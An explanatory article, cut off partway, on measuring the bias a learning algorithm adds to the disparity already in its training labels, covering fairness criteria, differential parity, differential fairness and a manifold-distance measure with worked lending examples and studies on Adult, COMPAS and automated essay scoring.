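# Measuring the bias a learning algorithm adds to the bias in its training data

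## Disparity in the labels and disparity in the predictions

A machine-learning model trained on records of unequal treatment can reproduce the inequality, reduce it or make it worse. Added bias is the bias in a model's outputs minus the bias in a baseline, usually the training data and occasionally an earlier model. Researchers call positive added bias "bias amplification". Detecting it requires comparing the outputs with the baseline, because one can't tell from the outputs alone whether the model copied a gap between groups or created it.

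In classification, a dataset is a table with one row per person or image. Most columns are features, the facts available for making a prediction, such as income, debts or years at the same address. One column holds the label, the outcome to predict, such as "good risk" or "bad risk". Another holds the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that defines the groups being compared. The label is what somebody recorded, so it may be wrong, and it may be wrong more often for one group than for the other.

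A classifier is a rule that turns features into a predicted label. Many classifiers compute a score, often an estimated probability, and compare it with a decision threshold. If a lender sets the threshold at 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.51 gets the loan and one who scores 0.49 doesn't. Developers fit the classifier on a training set and check it on a test set, which they keep out of the fitting because a classifier may do well on the training rows only by memorising them.

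Deleting the sensitive column is an obvious but weak precaution. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject it because other features often encode the missing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a lender whose model uses ZIP codes but not race. Where housing is segregated, the lender can still turn away a disproportionate number of Black borrowers.

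### How bias enters the data

"Biased data" covers several different faults, which need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. The first finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. Her dataset has too few women, so the detector improves when she adds more pictures of them. The second trains a model on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, and it rarely predicts that a woman is suitable. He also adds more women, but nothing changes because the assessors' ratings are biased and the new ratings have the same bias.

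The colleague's problem arises wherever past human decisions serve as labels. In *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) modelled the decisions of human evaluators on an online micro-lending platform and found both preference-based and belief-based gender bias. In their simulations, removing either kind raised the company's profits and narrowed the gender gap in true positive rates. They also trained algorithms on the real and simulated records, and found that the algorithms could mitigate both biases. A model can therefore be less biased than the decisions it was trained on, in which case the bias added by the algorithm is negative.

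The smile detector's problem, an unrepresentative sample, also occurs in much larger datasets. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures came from Pakistan or India. Even a proportional sample can include too few examples of a small group for an algorithm to learn from.

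The usual example of faulty measurement is crime. Nobody can observe all crime, so developers use arrests instead. But police patrol some communities more heavily than others, so the same conduct produces more arrests in one group. Suresh and Guttag point out that purely random measurement errors would average out given enough data, but errors that differ by group remain no matter how much data one gathers.

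A dataset can be accurate and still reflect injustice. If Black loan applicants have less wealth on average because of past discrimination, accurate data will show the difference, and a bank's model may score them lower as a result. A gap in the labels could therefore come from inaccurate records, accurate records of an unequal world, or both.

### What the learning procedure can add

According to the entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, choices made during training can disadvantage a group, as can the data. These choices include the type of model, the loss function (the formula for error that training minimises) and the tuning. The entry discusses the slogan "bias in, bias out", which blames only the data, under the heading of myths. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) also names algorithms as a separate source of unfairness, which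 can arise even when the data are unbiased. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses the term "learning bias", from a later version of Suresh and Guttag's framework, for modelling choices that widen gaps in performance.

A model trained only for accuracy can still widen a gap. One reason is that the loss function usually adds up everyone's errors, and Bian and Luo (2024) note in *Measuring Model-Induced Discrimination via Efficient Fairness Approximation* that the easiest way to lower the total may favour the privileged group. Applying a threshold to the scores can also widen the gap. Suppose a lender knows only which group each applicant belongs to, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other are good risks. The scores 0.6 and 0.4 are exactly right, but with a threshold of 0.5 the lender approves everyone in the first group and refuses everyone in the second. That rule is wrong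 about 40% of the people in each group, and no other rule with the same information does better. The gap grows from 20 percentage points in the labels to 100 in the decisions.

Useful features make the effect far less extreme, but it also occurs outside artificial examples. *Identifying and examining machine learning biases on Adult dataset* (2023) cites a case in which women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the training data and the model amplified the imbalance.

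### A lender with 200 applicants

For example, a lender might test a classifier on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The label is favourable if the lender's records list the applicant as a good risk, and the prediction is favourable if the model recommends the loan. A false positive is an applicant with a favourable prediction but an unfavourable label, and a false negative is the reverse.

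| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Favourable labels | 60 | 40 |
| Favourable predictions | 70 | 30 |
| True positives | 55 | 25 |
| False positives | 15 | 5 |
| False negatives | 5 | 15 |
| True negatives | 25 | 55 |

The label disparity is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable labels, which is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The prediction disparity is the same difference for favourable predictions, which is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

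A lender who compared accuracy across the two groups would find no problem, because the model agrees with the label for 80 of the 100 applicants in each. But its errors tend to go in opposite directions. The model grants a loan in 15 of its 20 errors in group A and denies one in 15 of its 20 errors in group B.

### Four standards of fairness

Write $G$ for the group, $Y$ for the label and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, with 1 as the favourable value. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable predictions:

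$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The loan model's prediction disparity is 0.40. This is also called the demographic parity gap, because it measures how far the model is from demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can meet this standard by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as it approves the same percentage of each. They also object that a perfect predictor fails the standard whenever the groups' true rates differ. A model that reproduced every label in the table would still have a gap of 0.20.

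Their own proposal, equal opportunity, looks only at people with favourable labels and requires that the model approve the same share of them in each group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

This share is the true positive rate. It is 55 out of 60, or 0.92, in group A and 25 out of 40, or 0.63, in group B. An applicant who is a good risk is much less likely to get the loan in group B than in group A.

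Predictive parity starts from the prediction and asks how often it is right:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

Among the applicants the loan model approves, the share who are good risks is nearly equal in the two groups: 55 out of 70 in group A (0.79) and 25 out of 30 in group B (0.83). The small difference runs the other way, with the higher share in group B.

That one model can nearly pass one test and plainly fail another is a matter of arithmetic, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. Let $p$ be the share of a group with label 1, PPV the share of positive predictions that are right, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then in every group

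$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

The factor $p/(1-p)$ is 1.5 for group A and 0.67 for group B. If a lender equalised both PPV and the true positive rate (1 − FNR) across the groups, the false positive rate in A would have to be 2.25 times that in B, unless the model made no false positives.

Chouldechova derived the formula to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that it satisfied predictive parity. Both were right about the numbers. In the data from Broward County, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. Because these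 rates differ, an imperfect tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

Individual fairness compares pairs of people rather than group averages. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that people who are similar for the purposes of the task receive similar treatment. Two applicants' chances may differ by no more than the distance between the applicants, which measures how different they are for that task. The standard therefore depends on the distance, which someone has to define for each task. The paper suggests that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. The counts in the table can't be used to check this standard because they don't record how similar any two applicants are.

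### Why these standards leave the source open

Demographic parity uses only the predictions, so when the predictions differ by 0.40 between groups, the measure is 0.40 whatever the gap in the labels. If the labels favoured 70% of group A and 30% of group B, the gap did not grow. If they favoured 50% of each group, the whole gap arose during learning. If they favoured 90% of group A and 10% of group B, the model halved the gap.

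Equal opportunity and predictive parity use the labels as the standard of correctness. A model that copies every label therefore passes both tests, however large the gap in the labels, and a model that widens the gap can pass too. If one approval in each group of the loan example changes, so that the 70 approvals in A include 56 good risks and the 30 in B include 24, predictive parity holds exactly, at 0.80 in both groups, but the prediction disparity is still 0.40. For equal opportunity, suppose the model approves 90% of the good risks in each group, plus 16 bad risks in A and none in B. It passes the test but approves 70 applicants in A and 36 in B, a gap of 0.34 compared with 0.20 in the labels.

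Failing equal opportunity doesn't show that a model has added disparity either. A model that approved 50 of the 60 good risks in A, and all 40 good risks plus 10 others in B, would close the gap between the groups completely. It would still fail equal opportunity, because its true positive rates would be 0.83 in A and 1.00 in B.

Individual fairness compares how a model treats pairs of applicants and does not take the labels into account. If the two groups differ in income, for example, a model can treat similar applicants alike and still approve far more of one group, whether or not the training labels show a gap of that size.

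Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that tests using only the label, the group and the score or prediction cannot always distinguish between scores that most people would judge differently. In one situation they describe, the most accurate score combines a feature that reflects the outcome, such as a driving record, with a stand-in for group membership, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home, which amounts to profiling. In the other, a single feature such as income differs between the groups and directly determines the chance of repayment, and the most accurate score is that feature. They choose probabilities that give labels, groups and scores exactly the same joint distribution in both situations, so any test confined to those quantities must give both scores the same result. Even with access to the features, telling the situations apart requires assumptions about what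 the features mean or what causes what.

The proof shows that such statistics cannot identify the causes of a disparity, but we can still compare the gap between groups in the records with the gap in the model's output for the same people. This comparison doesn't depend on a theory of why the groups differ, though it requires labels that can serve as a baseline, which is demanding when the labels are themselves biased.

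The gap between groups is 0.20 in the lender's records and 0.40 in the model's predictions. A natural first step is to subtract one from the other, which compares differences in rates. Disparity can also be expressed through ratios of probabilities, distances between applicants, or correlations between group and outcome, and each can give a different result for the same 200 people. How much of the 0.40 is attributed to the learning procedure can therefore depend on the measure.

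## The change in group disparity from labels to predictions

The most direct way to measure added bias is to subtract the label disparity from the prediction disparity. Write $D_Y$ for the label disparity and $D_{\hat{Y}}$ for the prediction disparity, each as group A's rate minus group B's. Then

$$\text{added bias} = D_{\hat{Y}} - D_Y$$

For the loan model this is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

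Group A is the group with the higher rate of favourable labels, so a positive result means that the model widened the existing gap. A negative result can mean that the model narrowed the gap or reversed it. If the model had approved 30% of group A and 60% of group B, the prediction disparity would be −0.30 and the added bias −0.50. The lender would have replaced a gap of 0.20 in favour of A with a gap of 0.30 in favour of B, but the added bias alone would not show this. Reports of added bias should therefore include both disparities.

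The labels and predictions should also be for the same people. Suppose an analyst takes labels from the training set, where the gap is 0.20, and predictions from a test set where the gap in the labels is 0.23. A model that predicted every test label correctly would seem to have added 0.03 to the gap.

### How errors change the gap

A model can change a group's favourable rate only by making errors. A false positive adds a favourable outcome that was not in the records, and a false negative takes one away. Write $\text{TP}_g$, $\text{FP}_g$ and $\text{FN}_g$ for the true positives, false positives and false negatives as shares of everyone in group $g$. (The false positive rate in Chouldechova's formula is a different quantity, because its denominator includes only people with unfavourable labels.) Everyone with a favourable label is either a true positive or a false negative, and everyone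 with a favourable prediction is either a true positive or a false positive:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid g) = \text{TP}_g + \text{FN}_g$$

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g) = \text{TP}_g + \text{FP}_g$$

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the true positives. The group's favourable rate changes by $\text{FP}_g - \text{FN}_g$, and the added bias is the change for A minus the change for B:

$$\text{added bias} = (\text{FP}_A - \text{FN}_A) - (\text{FP}_B - \text{FN}_B) = (\text{FP}_A - \text{FP}_B) + (\text{FN}_B - \text{FN}_A)$$

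The loan model makes 15 false positives and 5 false negatives among the 100 applicants in group A, so A's approval rate rises by 0.10. In group B it makes 5 false positives and 15 false negatives, so B's approval rate falls by 0.10. The added bias is 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0.20. Half of it comes from the extra false positives in A and half from the extra false negatives in B.

A perfectly accurate model adds nothing to the disparity, but a very inaccurate one can do the same. Suppose the lender's model approved 20 of the 60 good risks and all 40 bad risks in group A, and none of the 40 good risks and 40 of the 60 bad risks in group B. It would approve 60 applicants in A and 40 in B, matching the number of good risks recorded in each group, but it would misclassify 80% of the applicants in both.

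Still, the added bias can't exceed the sum of the two groups' error rates, because the net change in a group's rate can't exceed that group's error rate. With errors on 20% of each group, the loan model could have added at most 0.40. The lender who knew only each applicant's group reached the limit because every error in A was a false positive and every error in B was a false negative, so error rates of 40% in each group widened the gap by 0.80.

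### Scoring the answers of English learners

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this subtraction and the error identity to study automated scoring of school science tests. It compared students who are still learning English with all other students, and treated the top score as the favourable outcome. The answers came from the eighth-grade California Science Test, on which human raters give each short answer 0, 1 or 2 points. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and a median of 3.76% of their answers earned the top score.

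Testing is difficult because a question with 200 answers from English learners may have ten or fewer at the top score. So the researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each, which gave them enough high-scoring English learners in the test sets. But they trained on only 1% of the training data, about 1,400 answers per question, to reflect how little is usually available. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to score the answers, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

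The model widened the gap on all five questions. The added bias ranged from 0.0073 to 0.0156, with a mean of 0.0119, or about 1.2 percentage points. This increased the gap already in the data by 3.4% to 9.0%. The increase was statistically significant on every question across the ten runs (p < 0.01). The effect is small, but a school could not have noticed it from the model's accuracy, which was 89% to 94%.

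Wang and colleagues start their explanation with the loss function, which weights each group by its share of the data. High-scoring English learners wrote less than 1% of the answers, so a model can do badly on them while barely raising its average error. It learns what a top answer looks like mainly from other students, and it may treat their phrasing as a sign of scientific knowledge. If so, there should be more false negatives among English learners and more false positives among everyone else.

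By the error identity, either pattern would widen the gap. But the identity uses shares of the whole group, and false negatives can't be a large share of a group in which few people have favourable labels. Suppose 4% of English learners and 20% of other students deserve the top score, and the model misses half of these high scorers among English learners but only 15% among other students. False negatives would then make up 2% of English learners and 3% of other students, even though the miss rate is more than three times as high for English learners. These false negatives would narrow the gap, so any widening would have to come from false positives. Wang and colleagues report the total rather than the separate error shares, so their results don't show which kind of error was responsible.

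They did test whether more examples would help. They gave each training set 20 additional high-scoring answers attributed to English learners. These were real answers from held-out data, copies of answers already in the training set, paraphrases by OpenAI's GPT-4o, or synthetic answers. For the synthetic answers, GPT-4o took the content of a top answer by another student and rewrote it in the style of an English learner, and a second model filtered out results that looked artificial. The table gives the added bias in each case, averaged over the ten runs.

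| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0097 | 0.0025 | 0.0107 | 0.0082 | −0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.0132 | 0.0088 | 0.0121 | 0.0132 | 0.0097 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.0034 | 0.0036 | 0.0075 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0170 | 0.0200 | 0.0223 | 0.0170 |
| 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0131 | 0.0119 | 0.0142 | 0.0050 |
| Mean | 0.0119 | 0.0090 | 0.0117 | 0.0131 | 0.0067 |

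Copying the rare answers gives them more weight in the loss but adds no variety, and on average it made almost no difference. Adding real or synthetic answers increases variety, and both lowered the mean added bias. This suggests that the model lacked varied examples, and that the low weight of the rare answers is only part of the explanation. On question 4, however, every addition increased the added bias. Results also varied about as much between runs of the same method as between methods, so the means are more informative than any single row.

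### Differential parity

Zero added bias is a weak condition because false positives and false negatives within a group cancel out. Yu, Xi and Shetty (2021), in *Differential Parity*, propose a stricter one. Two sets of decisions $R_0$ and $R_1$ about the same people satisfy differential parity if the difference between them is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute:

$$(R_0 - R_1) \perp G$$

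Differential parity can compare two sets of ratings even if neither is correct. Suppose one recruiter rates every female candidate one point higher than a colleague does, and every male candidate two points lower. The difference between their ratings depends on sex, so the two recruiters violate differential parity. The first recruiter favours women relative to the colleague, but we can't tell from the ratings which of them is fairer. Swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the measured disparity.

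When $R_0$ is a model's predictions and $R_1$ the labels, the difference is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct prediction. Differential parity then requires both groups to have the same share of false positives and the same share of false negatives. The loan model violates it, with 15% false positives and 5% false negatives in group A, and 5% false positives and 15% false negatives in group B.

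Yu and colleagues also define a weaker condition, relative statistical parity, which requires only that the average difference be the same in each group. For labels and predictions, this is the same as zero added bias. A model that made 20 false positives and 20 false negatives in group A and no errors in group B would meet the weaker condition, since the average difference is zero in both groups, but it would violate differential parity because all the errors are in group A.

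However, the paper's statistical test would miss this violation because it compares only the groups' average differences. It therefore tests for the same quantity as subtracting the disparities, but it is more precise because it matches the two decisions for each person. Most predictions agree with their labels, so the matched differences vary much less than the raw outcomes do. The test statistic is the gap between the two averages divided by its standard error, and for the loan model it is 3.23. Without the matching it would be 2.10, only slightly above the usual threshold of about 1.96.

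Trivial differences become statistically significant in large samples, so Yu and colleagues also require an effect size of at least 0.2. The effect size is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For the loan model, it is 0.46.

Their main experiment used 5,500 photographs of faces that 60 people had rated for beauty from 1 to 5. They compared three of the raters with one another and with the average of all 60. The first rater favoured women over men relative to the other two raters and the average, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 0.49. The researchers then repeated the tests on 10,000 random samples, each containing half of the photographs. The matched test detected the first rater's preference in every sample. The unmatched test detected it in 94% of samples against the second rater, 51% against the third and 10% against the average.

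They also analysed ratings by the doctoral admissions committee of a computing programme at the Rochester Institute of Technology. In 2022 the committee rated 148 applicants, and one member gave applicants with US degrees lower ratings, relative to other applicants, than the committee's final consensus did (effect size 0.52). The authors suggest warning that member before future rounds. But the comparison shows only that the member disagreed with the consensus, which may itself favour US degrees too much.

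Two people often judge different applicants, so their decisions can't be matched directly. One workaround is to train a model on the first person's decisions and compare its predictions with the second person's decisions. This assumes that the model reproduces the first person's bias exactly, with zero added bias. Yu and colleagues correct for the model's errors by measuring them against both people's decisions and subtracting. In 20 random splits of the photographs, the correction lowered the rate of false alarms from 15.5% to 9.5% and the rate of missed differences from 9.0% to 7.5%.

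### The Adult census study

Disparity can also be a ratio. Adult, one of the most common datasets in fairness research, contains about 48,000 records from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, as a stand-in for decisions such as lending. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) divided the disadvantaged group's rate of high incomes by the other group's rate. Researchers call this ratio disparate impact. A value of 1 means equal rates, and a lower value means a greater disparity.

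In the labels, women had high incomes at 0.36 times the rate of men, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for sampling error) of 0.343 to 0.377. People the census did not record as white had high incomes at 0.60 times the rate of white people (interval 0.566 to 0.635). The researchers trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, a decision tree, gradient boosting and a neural network). With all four, the ratio for gender was clearly lower in the predictions than in the labels. The ratio for ethnic origin was lower with every model except the decision tree, and the researchers concluded that there was no comparable increase in bias. The models were lightly tuned and the records are more than 30 years old, but the results establish that training can widen one gap in a dataset without clearly widening another.

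The pattern of errors explains the result on gender. Only about 24% of the people in the dataset had high incomes, and all the models recognised low incomes more reliably than high ones. This imbalance was stronger for women, so the models were more likely to miss a woman with a high income than a man with one. Besse and colleagues repeated the experiment after removing about half of the men to equalise the numbers of men and women, and the results were very similar. This is consistent with the under-representation explanation in the study of English learners, because high incomes were still as rare among women as before. Deleting the gender column also barely changed the results.

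The evidence is less clear for COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. Besse and colleagues compared white defendants with all others in the records of 7,214 people, and found a ratio of 0.76 for actual reoffending and 0.71 for the COMPAS score. The confidence intervals overlap (0.72 to 0.81 and 0.68 to 0.74), so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the score added to the disparity.

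Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, conclude that common prediction models increased the bias already in their dataset. They used causal methods to compare Black defendants with others who were similar in characteristics such as criminal history. After this adjustment, Black defendants' risk scores in the dataset were 12% to 19% higher. They therefore start from a disparity in risk scores that other characteristics don't explain, whereas a plain comparison of rates includes differences in age or criminal record.

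### Differential fairness

A ratio between two groups doesn't cover people who belong to several groups at once. A lender might approve women and men at similar rates, and Black and white applicants at similar rates, and still reject most Black women. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) developed a measure for such cases in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. It extends the 80% rule in US employment guidelines, under which a hiring process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's.

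A model is $\epsilon$-differentially fair if, for every outcome $y$ and every pair of groups $s_i$ and $s_j$,

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{\Pr(\hat{Y}=y \mid s_i)}{\Pr(\hat{Y}=y \mid s_j)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

The groups are all the combinations of the sensitive attributes, such as Black women with US nationality. On a single dataset, the smallest $\epsilon$ that satisfies the condition is the largest log ratio between any two groups for any outcome:

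$$\epsilon = \max_y \left[\ln \max_s \Pr(\hat{Y}=y \mid s) - \ln \min_s \Pr(\hat{Y}=y \mid s)\right]$$

If every group has the same rates, $\epsilon$ is 0. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of 0.223. The authors also prove that, for any nonnegative values assigned to the outcomes, one group's expected benefit is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times another's.

The maximum covers unfavourable outcomes as well as favourable ones, which can greatly affect $\epsilon$. In an example from the paper, an employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. Scores average 10 in one group and 12 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The employer hires about 31% of the first group and 93% of the second, a ratio of 3. But it rejects 69% of the first group and only 7% of the second, a ratio of more than 10. The larger ratio determines $\epsilon$, which is 2.337.

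Foulds and colleagues measure amplification by subtracting the $\epsilon$ of the labels from the $\epsilon$ of the classifier. In the loan example, the ratio of favourable labels is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, so $\epsilon$ for the data is ln 1.5 = 0.405. The ratio of favourable predictions is 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, so $\epsilon$ for the model is 0.847. (The ratios for unfavourable outcomes are the same here.) The amplification is 0.442, so the ratio between the groups grew by a factor of $e^{0.442}$, or 1.56. They call this a more politically conservative measure than $\epsilon$ because it leaves the disparity in the original data uncorrected.

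They tested an ordinary neural network on the Adult data, with groups defined by race, gender and US or foreign nationality, and on the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and gender. They measured $\epsilon$ using both "hard" counts of the model's decisions and "soft" counts, which add up the probabilities it assigns before the threshold is applied. The values for the data in this table come from subtraction.

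| | $\epsilon$ of the data | $\epsilon$ of the classifier | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, soft counts | 1.380 | 1.646 | 0.266 |
| Adult, hard counts | 1.905 | 2.115 | 0.210 |
| COMPAS, soft counts | 0.540 | 0.773 | 0.233 |
| COMPAS, hard counts | 0.546 | 0.897 | 0.351 |

The classifier amplified the disparity in every case. On Adult, the largest ratio between two groups rose from about 6.7 in the labels to 8.3 in the predictions, and on COMPAS it rose from about 1.7 to 2.5.

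Foulds and colleagues retrained the network with a penalty whenever its $\epsilon$ exceeded that of the data. Because training requires a smooth function, the penalty used soft counts. Measured with soft counts, amplification on COMPAS fell from 0.233 to −0.130, as intended, but in the actual decisions it fell only from 0.351 to 0.338. A lender or a court acts on decisions, so testing only the probabilities would have overstated the improvement. When the target for $\epsilon$ was zero instead of the data's value, amplification in the COMPAS decisions fell to −0.339, and accuracy fell from 70.0% to 68.6%.

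Taking the maximum over intersecting groups makes $\epsilon$ a worst-case measure. The approval rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and every other subgroup of women, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. Combining subgroups therefore can't increase the largest difference between groups, though it can hide it. Foulds and colleagues use this to prove that $\epsilon$ for the combined attributes is at least as large as $\epsilon$ for any of them alone. In one of their tests on Adult, $\epsilon$ was 1.027 for gender, 0.919 for race and 1.975 for race, gender and nationality together.

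Another of their examples is an imaginary university that rejects 22% of applicants of one gender and 17% of the other, which gives an $\epsilon$ of only 0.233 for gender. But it rejects about 7% of applicants in one combination of gender and race and 31% in another, and $\epsilon$ for the combinations is 1.511.

The formula deliberately does not weight groups by size. Subgroup fairness, an alternative measure, multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population, and Foulds and colleagues object that small minorities then hardly count. Without that weighting, however, a handful of people can determine the result, so it is uncertain when groups are small.

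Subtracting one worst case from another also leaves out the other groups. Suppose the favourable rates for three groups are 50%, 40% and 20% in the labels, and 50%, 20% and 20% in the predictions. The largest ratio is 2.5 in both, so the amplification is zero, even though the model has halved the middle group's rate. To find such changes, an analyst has to compare the labels with the predictions for each group separately.

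Both $\epsilon$ and the amplification describe a model's outputs, which may not be the final decisions. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Fairness*, give the example of a judge who sees a risk score but also knows other things about the defendant. The judge may depart from the score in ways that help one group more than another. In such cases, they suggest calculating $\epsilon$ from the judge's final decisions, so that it measures the judge and the algorithm together.

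### When the difference and the ratio disagree

In the loan example the difference and the log ratio both increase, but they can move in opposite directions, especially when favourable outcomes are rare. For example, if 2% of group A and 1% of group B have favourable labels, and a model gives favourable predictions to 1% of A and 0.4% of B, the difference falls from 1 to 0.6 percentage points while the log ratio rises from log 2 to log 2.5.

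| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.010 | 0.693 |
| Predictions | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.006 | 0.916 |
| Change | | | −0.004 | +0.223 |

The model reduced the bias as measured by subtraction but amplified it as measured by differential fairness. Both calculations are correct. With 10,000 people in each group, favourable outcomes fell from 200 to 100 in group A and from 100 to 40 in group B. The difference between the groups shrank because A lost more outcomes (100 compared with 60), but the ratio grew because B lost a larger proportion (60% compared with 50%).

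The difference changes according to how many percentage points each group's rate gains or loses, and the log ratio changes according to the factor by which each rate is multiplied. If a model halves every group's rate, the difference halves but the ratio stays the same. A model can therefore narrow the difference by giving fewer people a favourable outcome. In this example, if the groups are of equal size, a model that refused everyone would remove the difference and still agree with 98.5% of the labels.

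The opposite disagreement is possible when favourable outcomes become more common. If the groups' favourable rates are 40% and 20% in the labels and 80% and 50% in the predictions, the difference grows from 0.20 to 0.30, but disparate impact rises from 0.5 to 0.625, which is closer to equality. $\epsilon$ agrees with the difference because it also covers refusals, whose rates are 60% and 80% in the labels and 20% and 50% in the predictions. The largest ratio between the groups across both outcomes rises from 2, for favourable outcomes in the labels, to 2.5, for refusals in the predictions. Two ratio-based measures can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether they include the unfavourable outcome.

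This matters for the Adult study because Besse and colleagues reported ratios. The models they tested were worse at recognising high incomes than low ones. If those models also predicted high incomes less often than they occurred, the difference between men's and women's high-income rates could have shrunk even as the ratio moved further from 1.

The choice depends on what the analyst wants to know. The difference is more useful for estimating how many people a model affects. In the example with rare outcomes, the shortfall in group B relative to group A fell from 100 people per 10,000 to 60. The ratio is more useful for comparing individual chances. In the same example, a person in group B went from having half the chance of someone in group A to having two-fifths.

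Ratios also have a problem when a rate is zero. For the lender who approved everyone in one group and nobody in the other, subtraction gives an added bias of 0.80, but $\epsilon$ is infinite. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the count of each outcome in each group, but $\epsilon$ then depends on the constant. With 100 applicants in each group, $\epsilon$ is 4.6 if the constant is 1 and 6.9 if it is 0.1, for the same decisions.

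## The harmonic fairness measure and its maximum and average versions

Differences and ratios of rates depend only on how many people in each group receive each outcome. They are the same whether the man a lender approves and the woman it refuses have identical finances or very different ones. Bian and Luo's harmonic fairness measure via manifolds (HFM) takes the other features into account. It compares the distance between two groups when each person's record includes the label with the distance when the model's prediction replaces the label.

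Their starting point is individual fairness, or similar treatment for similar people. They picture each group's records as points on a manifold, a space that looks like ordinary flat space close up. If the principle holds, the manifold for the disadvantaged group should lie as close as possible to the one for the privileged group. In practice nobody constructs a manifold, and the distance between the two sets of data points stands in for it. (Nor does the formula contain a harmonic mean, despite the name.)

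### The distance between two groups

The analyst first splits the records by the sensitive attribute, say sex, into groups A and B, and then drops that attribute from the coordinates. If a column coded 0 for men and 1 for women stayed in, every man would be at least 1 away from every woman, however alike they were otherwise. The label becomes one more coordinate beside the remaining features, so the distance between person $i$ and person $k$ is

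$$d(i,k)=\sqrt{\sum_m (x_{im}-x_{km})^2+(y_i-y_k)^2}$$

where $x_{im}$ is person $i$'s value for feature $m$ and $y_i$ is person $i$'s label. This is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. With labels of 0 and 1, two people with the same features and opposite labels are exactly 1 apart.

The next step is to find each person's nearest neighbour in the other group. The set distance is the largest of these nearest-neighbour distances:

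$$H_Y=\max\left\{\max_{i\in A}\,\min_{k\in B} d(i,k),\ \max_{k\in B}\,\min_{i\in A} d(i,k)\right\}$$

Mathematicians call this the Hausdorff distance. It is the smallest distance within which everyone in either group has a neighbour from the other. The formula includes both directions because the results can differ. If every record in B had an exact copy in A, but A also contained some people unlike anyone in B, the largest distance from B to A would be zero, but the largest distance from A to B would not.

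Replacing the labels with predictions gives a second set distance, $H_{\hat{Y}}$. Both distances use the same features, so they can differ only if the predictions differ from the labels.

The numbers in the following example and in the later tests are invented, not taken from the papers. Each group has three people, described by one feature. The model changes only the last person's outcome, from 1 to 0.

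| Person | Feature | Label | Prediction | Nearest-neighbour distance with labels | Nearest-neighbour distance with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.005 |
| A3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 1.044 |
| B1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| B2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| B3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Largest | | | | 0.300 | 1.044 |
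| Mean | | | | 0.167 | 0.508 |

Including the label in the distance changes B2's nearest neighbour in A from A2 to A1. A2's feature differs from B2's by only 0.1, but its label is the opposite, so the full distance is $\sqrt{0.1^2+1^2}=1.005$. A1 has the same label as B2 and is 0.3 away.

Changing B3's prediction changed three distances. B3's nearest neighbour was A2, at a distance of 0.1, and is now A1, at 0.5. A2 and A3 are also further from group B, because B3 had been the only member of that group with a favourable outcome. A3's distance is now $\sqrt{0.3^2+1^2}=1.044$, the largest of the six.

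### The score for two groups

Bian and Luo define HFM for two groups as the ratio of the set distances minus 1:

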